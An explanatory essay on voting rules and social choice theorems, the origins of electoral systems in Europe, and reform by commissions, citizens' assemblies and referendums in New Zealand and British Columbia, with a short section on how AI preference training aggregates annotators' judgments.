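# How institutions have chosen their voting rules, and who should choose the rule that combines preferences in AI training

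## What is an aggregation rule, and why does the choice of one matter?

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences or judgments into one collective result. Electorates need one to fill an office, and prize juries need one to pick a winner. Companies that train AI models on people's opinions of the models' answers need one too. The field that studies these procedures, social choice theory, has its roots in eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet each defended a different rule. Scholars still argue over which of them was right. The underlying difficulty shows up with only 100 ballots and three options, A, B and C:

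| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 35 | C | B | A |
| 25 | B | C | A |

With the same ballots, each of the three options can win, depending on the rule. If only first choices count, A wins with 40 votes. A second rule drops the option with the fewest first choices, which is B, and passes its 25 ballots to the next choice on each. C then beats A by 60 to 40. A third rule gives each option two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. B then wins with 125 points, against 95 for C and 80 for A. B also beats each of the others in a two-way vote, A by 60 to 40 and C by 65 to 35.

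These ballots are ordinary. If A is on the left, B in the middle and C on the right, every voter prefers the options nearer to their own position. B is the compromise candidate, whom few voters rank first and none rank last. A wins on first choices but is the last choice of 60 voters.

### The main rules

The method that elects A is plurality, or first past the post. Each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. It is the most widely used rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* connects this with how easy it is to use and understand. The method that elects C is ranked-choice voting, also called instant-runoff voting or the alternative vote. Voters rank the options, and the count repeatedly eliminates the last-placed option and transfers its ballots until one option has a majority. The points method is the Borda count. With n options, a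 first place earns n − 1 points, a second place n − 2, and so on down to zero, and the option with the highest total wins.

A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. B is one, but some sets of ballots produce none, so a rule that relies on head-to-head votes needs a way to handle that case. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win. The version in Grossi's *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) subtracts losses from wins, which gives B a score of 2, C a score of 0 and A a score of −2.

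Borda and Condorcet would both have elected B here, but their rules can disagree. In a set of 81 ballots that Condorcet published in 1785, A beats B head-to-head by 41 to 40, while B leads the Borda count by 109 points to 101. Condorcet's followers hold that A should win because a majority prefers A to each rival. The mathematician Donald Saari replies that 33 of the ballots form balanced groups that cancel out, and that 28 of the remaining 48 put B first while 20 put A first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unsettled.

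Under approval voting, voters mark every option they accept, and the option with the most marks wins. The same rankings can produce different winners, depending on how many options each voter marks. If all 100 voters mark only their favourite, A wins. If they all mark their top two, B wins with 100 marks. If the 25 voters who like B best also mark C, and everyone else marks only their favourite, C wins with 60.

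Legislatures have many seats to fill, so they can also use proportional representation, which is any system that gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. One version is the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates in a district with several seats. Candidates who reach a quota of votes win seats, and their surplus votes and the ballots of eliminated candidates transfer to the voters' next choices. In mixed-member proportional representation, voters usually cast one vote for a local representative and one for a party. Parties then receive additional seats from their lists until their totals roughly match their shares of the party vote.

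A supermajority threshold requires a share of votes above one half, such as two thirds, before a proposal passes. B's majorities of 60 and 65 both fall short of two thirds. If A were the existing policy, no alternative could replace it under that threshold, even though most voters like A least.

When there are only two options, most rules for picking a single winner reduce to simple majority, but the choice of threshold still matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines a rule as any way of assigning an outcome to each possible set of votes. Three voters choosing between two options, with ties as a possible outcome, could therefore use any of 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only one that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds to added support. A two-thirds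 requirement for change doesn't treat the options alike, because it favours the status quo. People sometimes want one option favoured, as in a jury system that presumes innocence.

### Two impossibility theorems

With three or more options there is no counterpart to May's result that everybody accepts, and Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, showed why in 1950. Earlier writers had taken particular procedures and studied their properties. Arrow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* recounts, listed the properties first and asked which procedures have them. The starting point was a puzzle that Condorcet had found. One voter ranks three options ABC, another BCA and another CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. (Arrow's own options were disarmament,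 cold war and hot war.)

Take two or more voters, three or more options, and a rule that turns the voters' rankings into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule satisfies all of these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Ordering*: the collective result is a complete ranking with no circles in it.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
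- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no single voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

Suppose a rule accepts any combination of voter preferences, follows the voters when they all agree, and gives no single voter the power to dictate the result. That rule will either sometimes rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, or sometimes let voters' opinions of a third option decide between two others.

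Most rules in use violate independence, and the 100 ballots show how. Suppose C withdraws, which in Arrow's framework amounts to every voter ranking C last. Under plurality, B now beats A by 60 to 40, so A had won only because C split the vote with B. Ranked-choice voting also violates independence. C wins when all three run, but if A withdraws, B beats C by 65 to 35. Under the Borda count, suppose the 35 voters who put C first swap A and B lower down their ballots. No voter has changed their order of A and C, but A rises from 80 points to 115 and passes C, which stays at 95.

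At least one condition has to be dropped, and dropping different ones leads to quite different rules. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, keep independence and relax universal domain. Their favoured rule elects the Condorcet winner. It meets their conditions whenever the voters' rankings cannot form a circle, and they prove that no other rule meets them across as wide a range of electorates. The 100 voters are such an electorate, since preferences that follow a left-right line never produce a circle. Dasgupta and Maskin report that Condorcet winners nearly always exist in real elections in places with long experience of ranked ballots, such as Australia and Ireland, but they say this in a footnote and give no figures.

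In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) also argues for relaxing independence, because Arrow's condition discards evidence about how strongly people feel. A voter who places z between x and y probably sees a larger gap between x and y than a voter who places them side by side. Maskin therefore lets the collective order of x and y also depend on how many options each voter puts between them. This weaker condition still rules out vote splitting, and the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies it together with a few mild conditions that nearly every familiar rule meets. Maskin's proof assumed an infinitely divisible electorate. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extended it to finite electorates by adding a further condition.

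So the same economist has helped to prove a uniqueness theorem for each side of the argument between Condorcet and Borda. Both theorems are correct, but they weaken different demands. Proof can't settle which demand to weaken, so a person or a body has to decide, and that decision will sometimes determine who wins.

Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility disappears if the rule can use comparable measures of how much each person gains or loses, rather than rankings alone. In an election, though, voters supply these measures themselves and can benefit from exaggerating. Dasgupta and Maskin imagine a citizen who honestly rates two candidates 8 and 7 out of ten, but who can help the favourite most by reporting 10 and 1.

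Strategic voting means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences to get a better result, and rankings invite it as well as grades. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, proved the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. It applies when voters may submit any ranking, the rule always produces exactly one winner without using chance, and at least three options can win. Under these conditions, either one voter is a dictator or, in some situation, a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard's own theorem covers ballots of any form, including grades and approvals. It shows that, outside trivial cases, no system without chance can guarantee every voter a ballot that is best whatever the others do.

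A single voter can sometimes change the winner by misreporting their preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, five people use the Borda count on four candidates, and C leads A by 10 points to 9. One voter, who ranks the candidates A, C, B, D, can submit A, B, D, C instead, which cuts C to 8 points and makes A the winner. In the example with 100 voters, changing the winner takes a small group. Under ranked-choice voting, 8 of the 40 people who like A best could put B first. A would then have 32 first choices, B 33 and C 35, so A would be eliminated and B would beat C by 65 to 35. The eight would get their second choice instead of C, their last.

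Electing the Condorcet winner is safer on ballots like these, but only if false ballots also fit the left-right order. If the 35 voters who favour C pretend to prefer A to B, then A beats B by 75 to 25, B still beats C, and C still beats A. The outcome then depends on how the rule resolves this cycle.

People disagree about how much strategic voting matters. Dasgupta and Maskin see two problems: false ballots distort the result, and voters must study one another as well as the candidates. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice, see nothing wrong in voting for a compromise that one prefers to the likely winner, as supporters of Ralph Nader did when they voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election. Voters also rarely know enough about other people's ballots to manipulate well, and under some rules the calculation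 can be intractable. These obstacles are much more reassuring for an electorate of millions than for a jury of nine who know each other's tastes.

### Strategy over the rules themselves

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is about voting under a fixed rule. People can also back a rule because of whom they expect it to help, which is strategic rule choice. If people could foresee the 100 ballots, supporters of A would want plurality, supporters of C would want ranked-choice voting, and supporters of B would want the Borda count or the Copeland rule. A group that got its preferred rule could then vote honestly and still win. Putting the rule to a vote does not obviously help, since that vote needs a rule as well.

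A chair who controls the voting procedure can influence the outcome more than any voter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three voters who rank four candidates, from best to worst, as BDCA, ABDC and CABD. The chair first puts A against B, and A wins. The chair then puts A against C, and C wins, and finally C against D, and D wins. D takes the office even though all three voters prefer B to D and voted truthfully in every round.

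Protecting against strategic voting therefore doesn't stop people from choosing the rule strategically. Strategic rule choice is harder when people don't know which options they will be voting on. Maskin remarks that nobody yet knows this if a society adopts its rule well before using it. A party with good polling, however, has a better idea of what to expect. A group's argument for a rule also isn't wrong just because the group would benefit. The supporters of B, for example, have both a selfish reason and a respectable one to favour head-to-head votes.

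### Acceptance and deserved authority

A rule has to produce decisions that the losers will accept. This is called legitimacy, a term with two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in social philosophy, separates the question of why people put up with the power of others from the question of whether they should.

The sociologist Max Weber asked why people obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that an order is legitimate when those who live under it believe in it, whether because it is old, because they have faith in its leaders, or because they trust its legality. He thought that such belief makes an order more stable than self-interest or habit can. Philosophers such as John Rawls and Joseph Raz have asked instead what would justify power, or give an authority a real right to rule. In their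 sense of the word, a government that everybody obeys may still lack legitimacy.

Legitimacy, used here without a qualifier, means that people actually accept a voting rule, including those who lose under it. This can differ from whether the rule deserves authority. Voters may accept A's victory under plurality because their country has always voted that way, even though 60 in 100 of them ranked A last. A rule with excellent mathematical properties may deserve authority but never gain acceptance, because voters cannot follow the count. The distinction is useful even though the political theorist David Beetham ties the two together, arguing that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs can justify it, which requires more than their believing in it.

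### Why AI training needs a rule

Preference training uses people's judgments about which of an AI model's outputs are better to train that model. In the common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. Engineers then fit a reward model, which gives each output a single score, to these choices, and train the AI model to produce outputs that score well. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that the method assumes one true set of scores behind everybody's choices and treats any disagreement as noise. But annotators disagree for real reasons. If A, B and C were three answers from a chatbot and the 100 voters were its annotators, the reward model would still have to put the three in a single order. Fitting the reward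 model therefore aggregates the annotators' preferences, and the usual procedure implicitly uses a rule close to a Borda count.

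## Why do political parties pick the electoral systems they do?

In most democracies, the parties in parliament write the law under which they are elected. This lets them choose rules that benefit them, and most explanations of their choices start from self-interest. In *The Strategy and History of Electoral System Choice*, the political scientist Josep Colomer proposes a "micro-mega rule", which predicts that large parties will prefer small assemblies and districts with few seats, which keep competitors out, while small parties will prefer large assemblies and districts with many seats, which let them in.

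The main event the theory has to explain is the spread of proportional representation in Europe. In the late nineteenth century every advanced country elected its parliament by plurality or two-round majority voting. Belgium switched to proportional representation in 1899, and by 1919 Germany, Italy and all the small European states had done the same. Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had not.

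### The socialist threat

The best-known explanation is in Carles Boix's *Setting the Rules of the Game* (1999), which builds on earlier work by the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan. Boix argues that electoral rules push people to coordinate. In a district with only one seat, supporters of a candidate who has no chance tend to move to a stronger one, though they have less reason to under proportional representation. In his account, governing parties foresee this and choose the rule that keeps them in power, so a system that serves them well survives until the electorate changes. Their choice then depends on how strong the new parties are and whether the old ones can unite voters against them.

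Universal male suffrage was the change that mattered. In Belgium, Sweden and Italy, the electorate grew from about a tenth of the male population to all adult men, and many of the new voters were socialists. Boix's example places voters evenly along a line from 0 (left) to 1 (right). At first only the right half can vote, and Liberals at 0.65 and Conservatives at 0.85 split it equally. When everyone gets the vote, a Socialist party enters just to the right of 0.35 and takes about half the votes, leaving about a quarter for each of the old parties. Under plurality the Socialists win, because their opponents can't tell which of the two equal parties to unite behind. Proportional representation would protect both old parties. But if one of them had a clear lead over the other, anti-socialist voters would switch to it, and it would do better to keep plurality.

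Boix places Britain in this last category, since the Conservatives dominated after the Liberals split during the First World War. Until 1921 most Labour members of parliament favoured proportional representation. By 1923–24 Labour had pulled ahead of the Liberals, and an overwhelming majority of its members opposed it.

To test the argument, Boix compared 22 countries between the wars. The outcome is each country's effective threshold, roughly the share of the vote that gives a party an even chance of a seat. It is 35% where districts have one seat, 17% where they have four, and below 1% where they have a hundred. The main explanatory variable, "threat", multiplies the socialist share of the vote by the effective number of other parties. That number weights parties by size (it is 1 divided by the sum of the squared vote shares), so two equal parties count as 2 and a 90–10 split counts as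 about 1.2. Threat and a country's area together account for 61% of the variation in thresholds. Boix's model predicts these thresholds, in per cent:

| Effective number of non-socialist parties | Socialists at 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 24.6 | 22.3 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 22.3 | 17.6 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 24.6 | 17.6 | 10.7 | 3.8 |

A strong left or a divided right lowers the electoral threshold only a little on its own, but the two together lower it a lot. Germany fits this pattern well. Before the First World War, its socialists had about 34% of the vote and the effective number of other parties was 6, and its threshold in 1919 was 1.84%. But the model's prediction for the strongest left and most divided right has a standard error of 8.3 points, so the model is least precise where it predicts the lowest threshold.

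### Do the parties come before the system?

Boix's account covers one period and one kind of newcomer, while Colomer (2005), in *It's Parties That Choose Electoral Systems (or Duverger's Laws Upside Down)*, makes a more general claim. In the 1950s the French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that plurality produces two-party systems and that proportional representation lets many parties flourish. Colomer accepts this but adds that the number of parties also affects which system they choose. Only a party with more than half the vote is sure to win under majority rule. When there are many parties, none can count on that much support, so proportional representation, which gives each party its share of seats, becomes the safer choice.

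Colomer collected 219 elections in 87 countries since the nineteenth century. In 37 countries that moved from majoritarian rules to proportional or mixed ones, the average number of effective parties was 3.9 in the last election under the old rules and 4.3 in the first under the new ones. By contrast, the average was 2.8 in 33 first elections held under majoritarian rules. So most of the parties existed before the switch, which makes it unlikely that proportional representation created them.

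The number of parties is nevertheless a weak guide to whether a country will switch. Colomer's statistical model of 70 elections implies a probability of change of about 27% with one effective party, 50% with three and 61% with four. It classifies 67.5% of cases correctly, compared with 53% for guessing "change" every time. Ireland, Latvia, Mexico and Moldova all switched with fewer than two effective parties.

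Colomer's comparison establishes the order of events but not politicians' motives. Politicians who sincerely thought it unfair to leave many voters unrepresented would produce the same pattern as politicians protecting their seats. Two-round voting, which 24 of the 37 countries used before they switched, may have encouraged small parties in the first place. Another 31 countries held their first elections under proportional rules, so Colomer could count their parties only after the choice. The data also include only one initial choice per country, which leaves out most of the later changes in France and Greece, where parties have rewritten the rules most often.

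### Employers and unions

Cusack, Iversen and Soskice (2007), in *Economic Interests and the Origins of Electoral Systems*, think that Boix gets the political effects of proportional representation backwards. It tends to bring more centre-left governments and more redistribution, so it was an odd choice for parties trying to hold off socialism. It is even odder that the right never repealed it, since centre and right parties together held most of the seats in these countries for most of the following 80 to 90 years.

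They also object that the old parties had an easier remedy. Seven of the countries that adopted proportional representation already had run-offs, in which right-wing voters could unite behind one candidate in the second round. Boix had already argued that when two parties are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of being the one that drops out and loses all its seats, so even a slightly cautious party would want to change the system.

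Another objection is that, in Boix's own example, the Liberals should prefer plurality. If the Conservatives stand aside under plurality, the Liberals face the Socialists alone, win half the time, and govern on their own programme. Under proportional representation, the Liberals would be in government just as often but would have to share it with the Conservatives. This calculation is right if parties care only about government policy, but Boix's parties want seats, and a party that stands aside wins none.

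The statistical objection is more serious. Boix sometimes measured the threat at the election that introduced proportional representation, when the new rules may already have affected how people voted. When Cusack and colleagues used earlier elections for three countries and dropped three others for lack of suitable data, the effect of threat shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Sweden accounts for most of the difference, because its left had 15% of the vote at the earlier election and 44% at the one Boix used. When Cusack's team also measured directly whether one party dominated the right, the effect nearly vanished. Boix, however, reports that using earlier elections does not change the result. The sample has only about 20 countries, so a few such decisions can reverse a finding.

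Their own explanation is economic. In some countries, employers and workers had both invested in skills that paid off only if they cooperated. Local guilds, rural cooperatives and town institutions had long managed this cooperation. Industrialisation moved the bargaining to the national level, and the parties that spoke for organised groups then wanted a parliament in which all of them had seats. Where craft unions fought employers for control of jobs, the right had nothing to gain from such a parliament and kept majoritarian rules to contain the left.

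To test this, Cusack and colleagues scored 18 countries from 0 to 5, giving one point each for guild traditions, rural cooperatives, coordinated employers, industry-wide or centralised unions, and a large skill-based export sector. Each extra point is associated with an effective threshold more than five percentage points lower. Adding the score to Boix's variables raises the share of variation explained from 7% to 83%.

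The scores behind that impressive number fall into two blocs. Eight northern and central European countries have the full 5 points, and six countries have none: Britain, Ireland, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Any other variable that separates the two groups, such as British rule, would do nearly as well in the regression. Boix mentions a study by André Blais and Louis Massicotte which found that former British colonies are especially likely to use plurality. Parties' self-interest may also have played a part. Boix suggests that colonial rule left behind parties that did well under plurality, such as the Congress Party in India, and that these parties then had no reason to change it.

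### What the historians' evidence adds

In *Historical Knowledge and Quantitative Analysis*, Marcus Kreuzer (2010) rechecked the historical record behind both studies, corrected the data and reran the tests. Emmenegger and Petersen (2015) recount in *Taking history seriously in comparative research* that Kreuzer judged Cusack and colleagues harshly and found Boix's approach "vindicated by the greater robustness of his findings". Cusack and colleagues replied that the historical criticisms were largely incorrect. In their *Web Appendix for "Coevolution of Capitalism and Political Representation"* (2010), they add that Boix's model also fails on the East European cases that Kreuzer had cited against theirs.

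Emmenegger and Petersen doubt that comparing countries can show why parties chose their electoral systems. They count four explanations for the same 20 or so countries, each with supporting evidence. Two are those of Boix and of Cusack and colleagues. In the third, Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser argue that the left forced proportional representation on the right with strikes and the threat of unrest. In the fourth, Blais and two co-authors argue that it spread by broad agreement, as democratic ideas took hold and people came to see it as the fairest system.

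The countries also did not decide independently. Sweden followed its neighbour Finland, Denmark and Norway came next, and a cluster of continental states switched in the turmoil after the First World War. Switzerland had been a stable democracy with universal male suffrage since 1848, whereas the Netherlands was introducing universal male suffrage at the same time as it switched. Parties are also coalitions of factions and rivals that trade one issue against another, so asking what "the right" wanted can be misleading. This is a good reason to put more weight on cases where the bargaining was recorded and less on any single regression.

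Politicians' own opinions also point to mixed motives. In *Why Politicians Like Electoral Institutions*, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Jeffrey Karp (2006) used surveys of politicians in several countries and found that those who had won under the existing rules were less willing to change them, but that ideology and beliefs about democracy also mattered.

### Why parties often leave the rules alone

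Electoral rules change less often than they would if every new majority rewrote them to suit itself. In *Manipulating Electoral Rules*, Kenneth McElwain examined 273 periods between elections in 19 democracies after the Second World War and found rule changes in only 38, even counting fairly small adjustments to district size. McElwain argues that change is rare because a proposal has to get through the party that makes it, the parliament, and sometimes the constitution.

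Japan's Liberal Democratic Party failed at the first stage. In 1973 a projection gave it 78.9% of the seats in the lower house under a proposed mixed system, up from 55.2%. The leaders wanted the reform, and the opposition did not have the votes to stop it. But the party's members of parliament had built personal followings in their districts, and younger ones feared losing their seats if the boundaries moved. Members could win without the party's endorsement, so the leaders had no good way to discipline them, and the proposal died.

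Ireland's Fianna Fáil, which had averaged 46% of first-preference votes and would have gained from plurality, got further. But the Irish constitution names the single transferable vote, so a change needs a referendum as well as a parliamentary majority. Fianna Fáil lost two referendums on the change, the second in 1968. McElwain's statistical results are consistent with these cases, showing that change is less likely when parties are divided internally, when no party can pass a law alone, and when the constitution fixes the electoral system. Such a constitutional barrier stops well-meant reforms as well as self-serving ones, and it protects whichever parties the original rules favoured.

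### France, 1985–86

The French Socialists faced none of these barriers in 1985. They had a majority in the National Assembly, and an ordinary law can change the electoral system in France. They were also heading for defeat under the two-round system, which tends to magnify a winner's lead. They replaced it with proportional representation by département and enlarged the Assembly to 577 seats.

In the March 1986 election, the Socialists won about 31% of the vote and a little over 200 seats. The mainstream right won about 45% and around 290 seats, just enough to govern. The far-right National Front won just under 10% and entered the Assembly with 35 seats. Jacques Chirac's new government promptly restored the two-round system. In 1988, the National Front won almost the same share of the vote but only one seat.

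The reform didn't save the Socialists' majority, but it probably made their defeat much smaller. In 1993, with the old rules back in force, the mainstream right won more than four fifths of the seats with about 44% of the first-round vote. The episode fits Boix's theory because a threatened government chose the rule that would limit its losses. It also shows that such a choice may not last long when the next majority can undo it with an ordinary law.

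### Italy's repeated changes

Italian parties have tried this more often, with worse results. In 1953 the Christian Democrats and their allies passed a law that gave a large bonus of seats to any alliance with more than half the vote. They won 49.8%, so the bonus did not apply, and parliament went back to ordinary proportional representation.

The next major change came in 1993, amid corruption scandals and after a referendum against the Senate rules. Parliament introduced a mixed system that filled three quarters of the seats by plurality. According to Colomer, some on the left expected the collapse of the Christian Democrats to leave the left dominant. Instead, Silvio Berlusconi founded a new party and allied it with others on the right, and in 1994 these alliances won 366 of the 630 seats in the lower house, while the left won 213. Colomer's earlier work treats the law as a "reactive"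 choice, made in response to the faults of the old system without a clear idea of how the new one would work. The new system did not reduce the number of parties, and it made their competition more polarised.

In December 2005, four months before an election, Berlusconi's majority changed the rules again. The new law was proportional but guaranteed at least 340 seats in the lower house to the coalition with the most votes. Romano Prodi's centre-left coalition won that bonus by about 25,000 votes out of some 38 million, and received 348 seats to the right's 281. The reform still helped the right in the Senate, where the law awarded bonuses region by region. Prodi had a margin of only two seats there, and his government fell in less than two years.

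In 2013 the bonus gave a centre-left coalition with just under 30% of the vote about 54% of the lower house, and the Constitutional Court struck it down that December. Matteo Renzi's government passed a replacement in 2015, with a run-off to decide who got the bonus, but the court rejected the run-off in 2017, before any election had used the law. Later that year parliament returned to a mixed system, which the Democratic Party had sponsored. In 2022 the Democrats' opponents on the right ran joint candidates in the single-member districts and won 237 of 400 seats with 44% of the vote.

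The parties behind these laws clearly wanted an advantage, but they kept misjudging who would get it. Self-interest is therefore a better guide to which rule politicians will support than to whether the rule will help them. Seat projections are based on the assumption that parties and voters will line up much as they did before. In Italy, the new rules gave parties a reason to regroup, and a very small swing could then decide who got the bonus.

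### Do voters choose rules in the same way?

Voters also want their side to win, though they have less at stake than politicians, who may lose their jobs. In *Citizens' preferences about voting rules* (2015), Blais, Jean-François Laslier and two colleagues studied French voters' opinions of several ways to elect a president. People tended to favour rules that would help the candidates they supported. Their opinions also depended on their general ideology and on whether a rule let them vote sincerely.

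Surveys of this kind cannot easily separate self-interest from principle, but in a laboratory experiment researchers can assign participants their interests. Damien Bol and colleagues (2023) had participants in France and Britain choose between plurality and approval voting for laboratory elections. Both self-interest and the participants' values influenced the choice. Referendums on electoral systems, like those in New Zealand and British Columbia, take the decision away from the politicians whose seats depend on it, but many voters will still have a favourite party in mind.

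## What happens when commissions, random citizens or referendums choose?

Even when voters make the final choice, somebody has already decided which systems appear on the ballot, how large a majority a change needs and when the vote takes place. In 1993, 53.9% of voters in New Zealand backed a new electoral system, and the country adopted it. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in the Canadian province of British Columbia backed a new system, but the change failed because the provincial government had set a threshold of 60%.

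### New Zealand

New Zealand elected its parliament by plurality for most of the twentieth century, and Labour and National dominated it from the 1930s. In 1978 Labour won about 10,000 more votes than National but only 40 seats to National's 51. In 1981 Labour again won slightly more votes and National again won more seats. Social Credit, a third party, won 21% of the vote that year but only two of the 92 seats. Paul Harris, writing as chief executive of the country's Electoral Commission, recalls that these results confirmed Labour's suspicion that the system was biased against it. Labour's interest in reform began much as theories of party self-interest would predict. But after winning the 1984 election, Labour asked an independent Royal Commission to consider the question instead of writing a new law itself.

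The commission had five members: a judge, a law professor, a political scientist, a retired government statistician and a Māori social researcher. They tested each system against ten criteria. Three were fair representation for parties, for minorities and for Māori. Another three were whether a system would encourage groups to respect one another's views, connect members of parliament with their constituents, and let voters take part easily and on equal terms. Three more were effective government, an effective parliament and effective parties. The last was legitimacy, including among people who would have preferred other decisions.

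Plurality did well on half of the criteria, including effective government and legitimacy, but the commission found "severe weaknesses" in plurality's treatment of parties, minorities and Māori. According to the ACE Project, an online encyclopedia of elections, the commission accepted that no system could fully meet all ten criteria and that some criteria mattered more than others. It chose mixed-member proportional representation (MMP) over the single transferable vote (STV) because MMP keeps single-member districts and usually gives more proportional results.

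The commission also recommended a binding referendum. Since 1956 the law had required the support of 75% of members of parliament or a simple majority in a referendum to change the method of voting. These thresholds were set 30 years before anyone knew which proposal they would apply to.

Neither large party wanted proportional representation, but the idea survived partly by accident. In a live television debate during the 1987 campaign, a leader of the Electoral Reform Coalition, a small pressure group, got the Labour prime minister to promise a referendum. The prime minister had misread the briefing notes and left out the word "not". A parliamentary committee then advised keeping plurality. Its Labour majority proposed a referendum on a weaker alternative, the supplementary member system, which allocates only the extra list seats in proportion to parties' votes, but the government held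 no referendum.

By then many voters thought that Labour had deceived them about its economic reforms, and the broken promise added to their distrust. According to an article in the Canadian magazine Policy Options, distrust of politicians was the most important cause of the change. Every party promised a referendum in the 1990 campaign, and National won and set the terms. In September 1992 its government asked voters whether they wanted to change the system and which of four alternatives they preferred. Voters would then choose between the most popular alternative and plurality in a binding vote.

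On a turnout of 55%, 84.7% voted for change, a far more lopsided result than anyone had expected. MMP took 70.5% of the votes on the alternatives, STV 17.4%, ranked-choice voting 6.6% and the supplementary member system 5.6%. Because MMP had an outright majority, it would also have beaten any of the others head-to-head, so splitting the reformers' votes among four alternatives didn't change the winner. Voting for change in 1992 was also a low-risk way to protest, since voters would get another chance to keep the old system.

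Before the binding vote in November 1993, Parliament passed a complete electoral law that would take effect automatically if a majority supported it. The law also required a review after two elections, and Harris reports that this reassured people who worried that the change would be irrevocable. The Campaign for Better Government, a well-funded group with business support, formed in May 1993 to oppose MMP, and support for MMP fell sharply once the group's advertising began. The group also unsuccessfully asked Parliament to require a majority of all registered voters. According to the New Zealand Electoral Commission's *A Royal Commission and two referendums*, MMP won by 53.9% to 46.1%. Turnout was 85%, so at most 46% of registered voters chose MMP, and it would have lost under the threshold the group proposed.

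The new system soon became unpopular. A coalition took office in late 1996 after nine weeks of negotiation, and from then on, polls that offered only plurality and MMP showed a majority for plurality. Polls with more options put MMP ahead, so the choice of options affected the results even in opinion surveys.

National promised another referendum in the 2008 campaign and held it with the 2011 election. The New Zealand Electoral Commission's *Overall Results* gives 57.8% for keeping MMP. Voters could also pick the system they would prefer if the country did change. Of those who gave a valid answer, 46.7% picked plurality, 24.1% the supplementary member system, 16.7% STV and 12.5% ranked-choice voting. A third of the ballots had no valid answer to this question. Plurality led without a majority, so if MMP had lost, its challenger could have depended on the method used to choose it, which was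 not the case in 1992.

### British Columbia

In 1996 British Columbia's Liberals won more votes than the New Democrats but lost the election. The Liberal leader, Gordon Campbell, promised to let a citizens' assembly review the voting system. In 2001 the Liberals won 77 of the 79 seats with 58% of the vote. Campbell kept the promise anyway, which is hard to explain by party interest.

The government and the legislature still set the assembly's conditions. The assembly could consider only how votes turn into seats, it had to work with the existing 79 seats, and any proposal would go to a referendum whose date and threshold were already fixed. The legislature approved these conditions unanimously.

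The British Columbia Citizens' Assembly's *Making Every Vote Count* (2004) reports that the organisers wrote to 23,034 people from the voters' list, of whom 1,715 replied that they were interested and 964 came to selection meetings. Staff then drew names from a hat, one man and one woman for each district. This draw produced no Indigenous members, so the organisers held another for two extra places, which brought the assembly to 161 including its chair. Although the draws were random, only about 7% of the people contacted had put themselves forward, so the members were probably more interested in politics than their neighbours were.

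From January to March 2004, members spent six weekends learning about electoral systems from the political scientists Kenneth Carty and Campbell Sharman. In May and June they held 50 public hearings, attended by about 3,000 people. They also received 1,603 written submissions. In the autumn they designed two systems for the province, a version of STV and a version of MMP, and judged them on proportional results, local representation and choice for voters. On 23 October they chose STV over MMP by 123 votes to 31. The next day they voted 142 to 11 against keeping plurality and 146 to 7 to recommend their version of STV, which they called BC-STV.

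These margins are large, but the staff considerably influenced how members reached their decisions. Ratner, who sat in on the meetings, reports in *The BC Citizens' Assembly* that when Carty listed eight desirable features and asked members for their top three, almost all of them chose the first three on the list. At Carty's suggestion, they designed the STV system first because it needed fewer decisions. When they voted, they had not yet settled the MMP system's regions or its formula for allocating seats. The limit of 79 seats also hurt MMP, which needs seats for party lists as well as for local members. The chair later told the members that the process would have been flawless if they had worked out MMP as fully as STV.

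*An Assessment of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform* (Redekop, 2005) suggests that members may have voted for what the experts taught them. Most had never heard of STV beforehand. About 60% of the written submissions favoured MMP and only 2 or 3% favoured STV. Redekop would have preferred six to ten experts to draw up the options and the public to choose among them, which is close to what New Zealand did.

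The submissions are weak evidence of what the public wanted because, as Ratner notes, campaign groups and a minor party organised many of them. Members also had their own reasons to move away from MMP. In the discussion group that Ratner watched, some disliked how little chance it gave independent candidates. Neither writer shows that the teachers deliberately steered members towards STV. But members who might have liked a finished MMP system never got to vote for one, and no one can know how many there were.

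Redekop's objection to the assembly's publicity is stronger. The final report promised that each party's share of seats would reflect its share of votes, but BC-STV would have used districts with only two or three seats in thinly populated areas. Suppose 30,000 people vote in a two-seat district. A candidate needs 10,001 votes to be sure of a seat, so a party with just over two thirds of the vote can win both seats.

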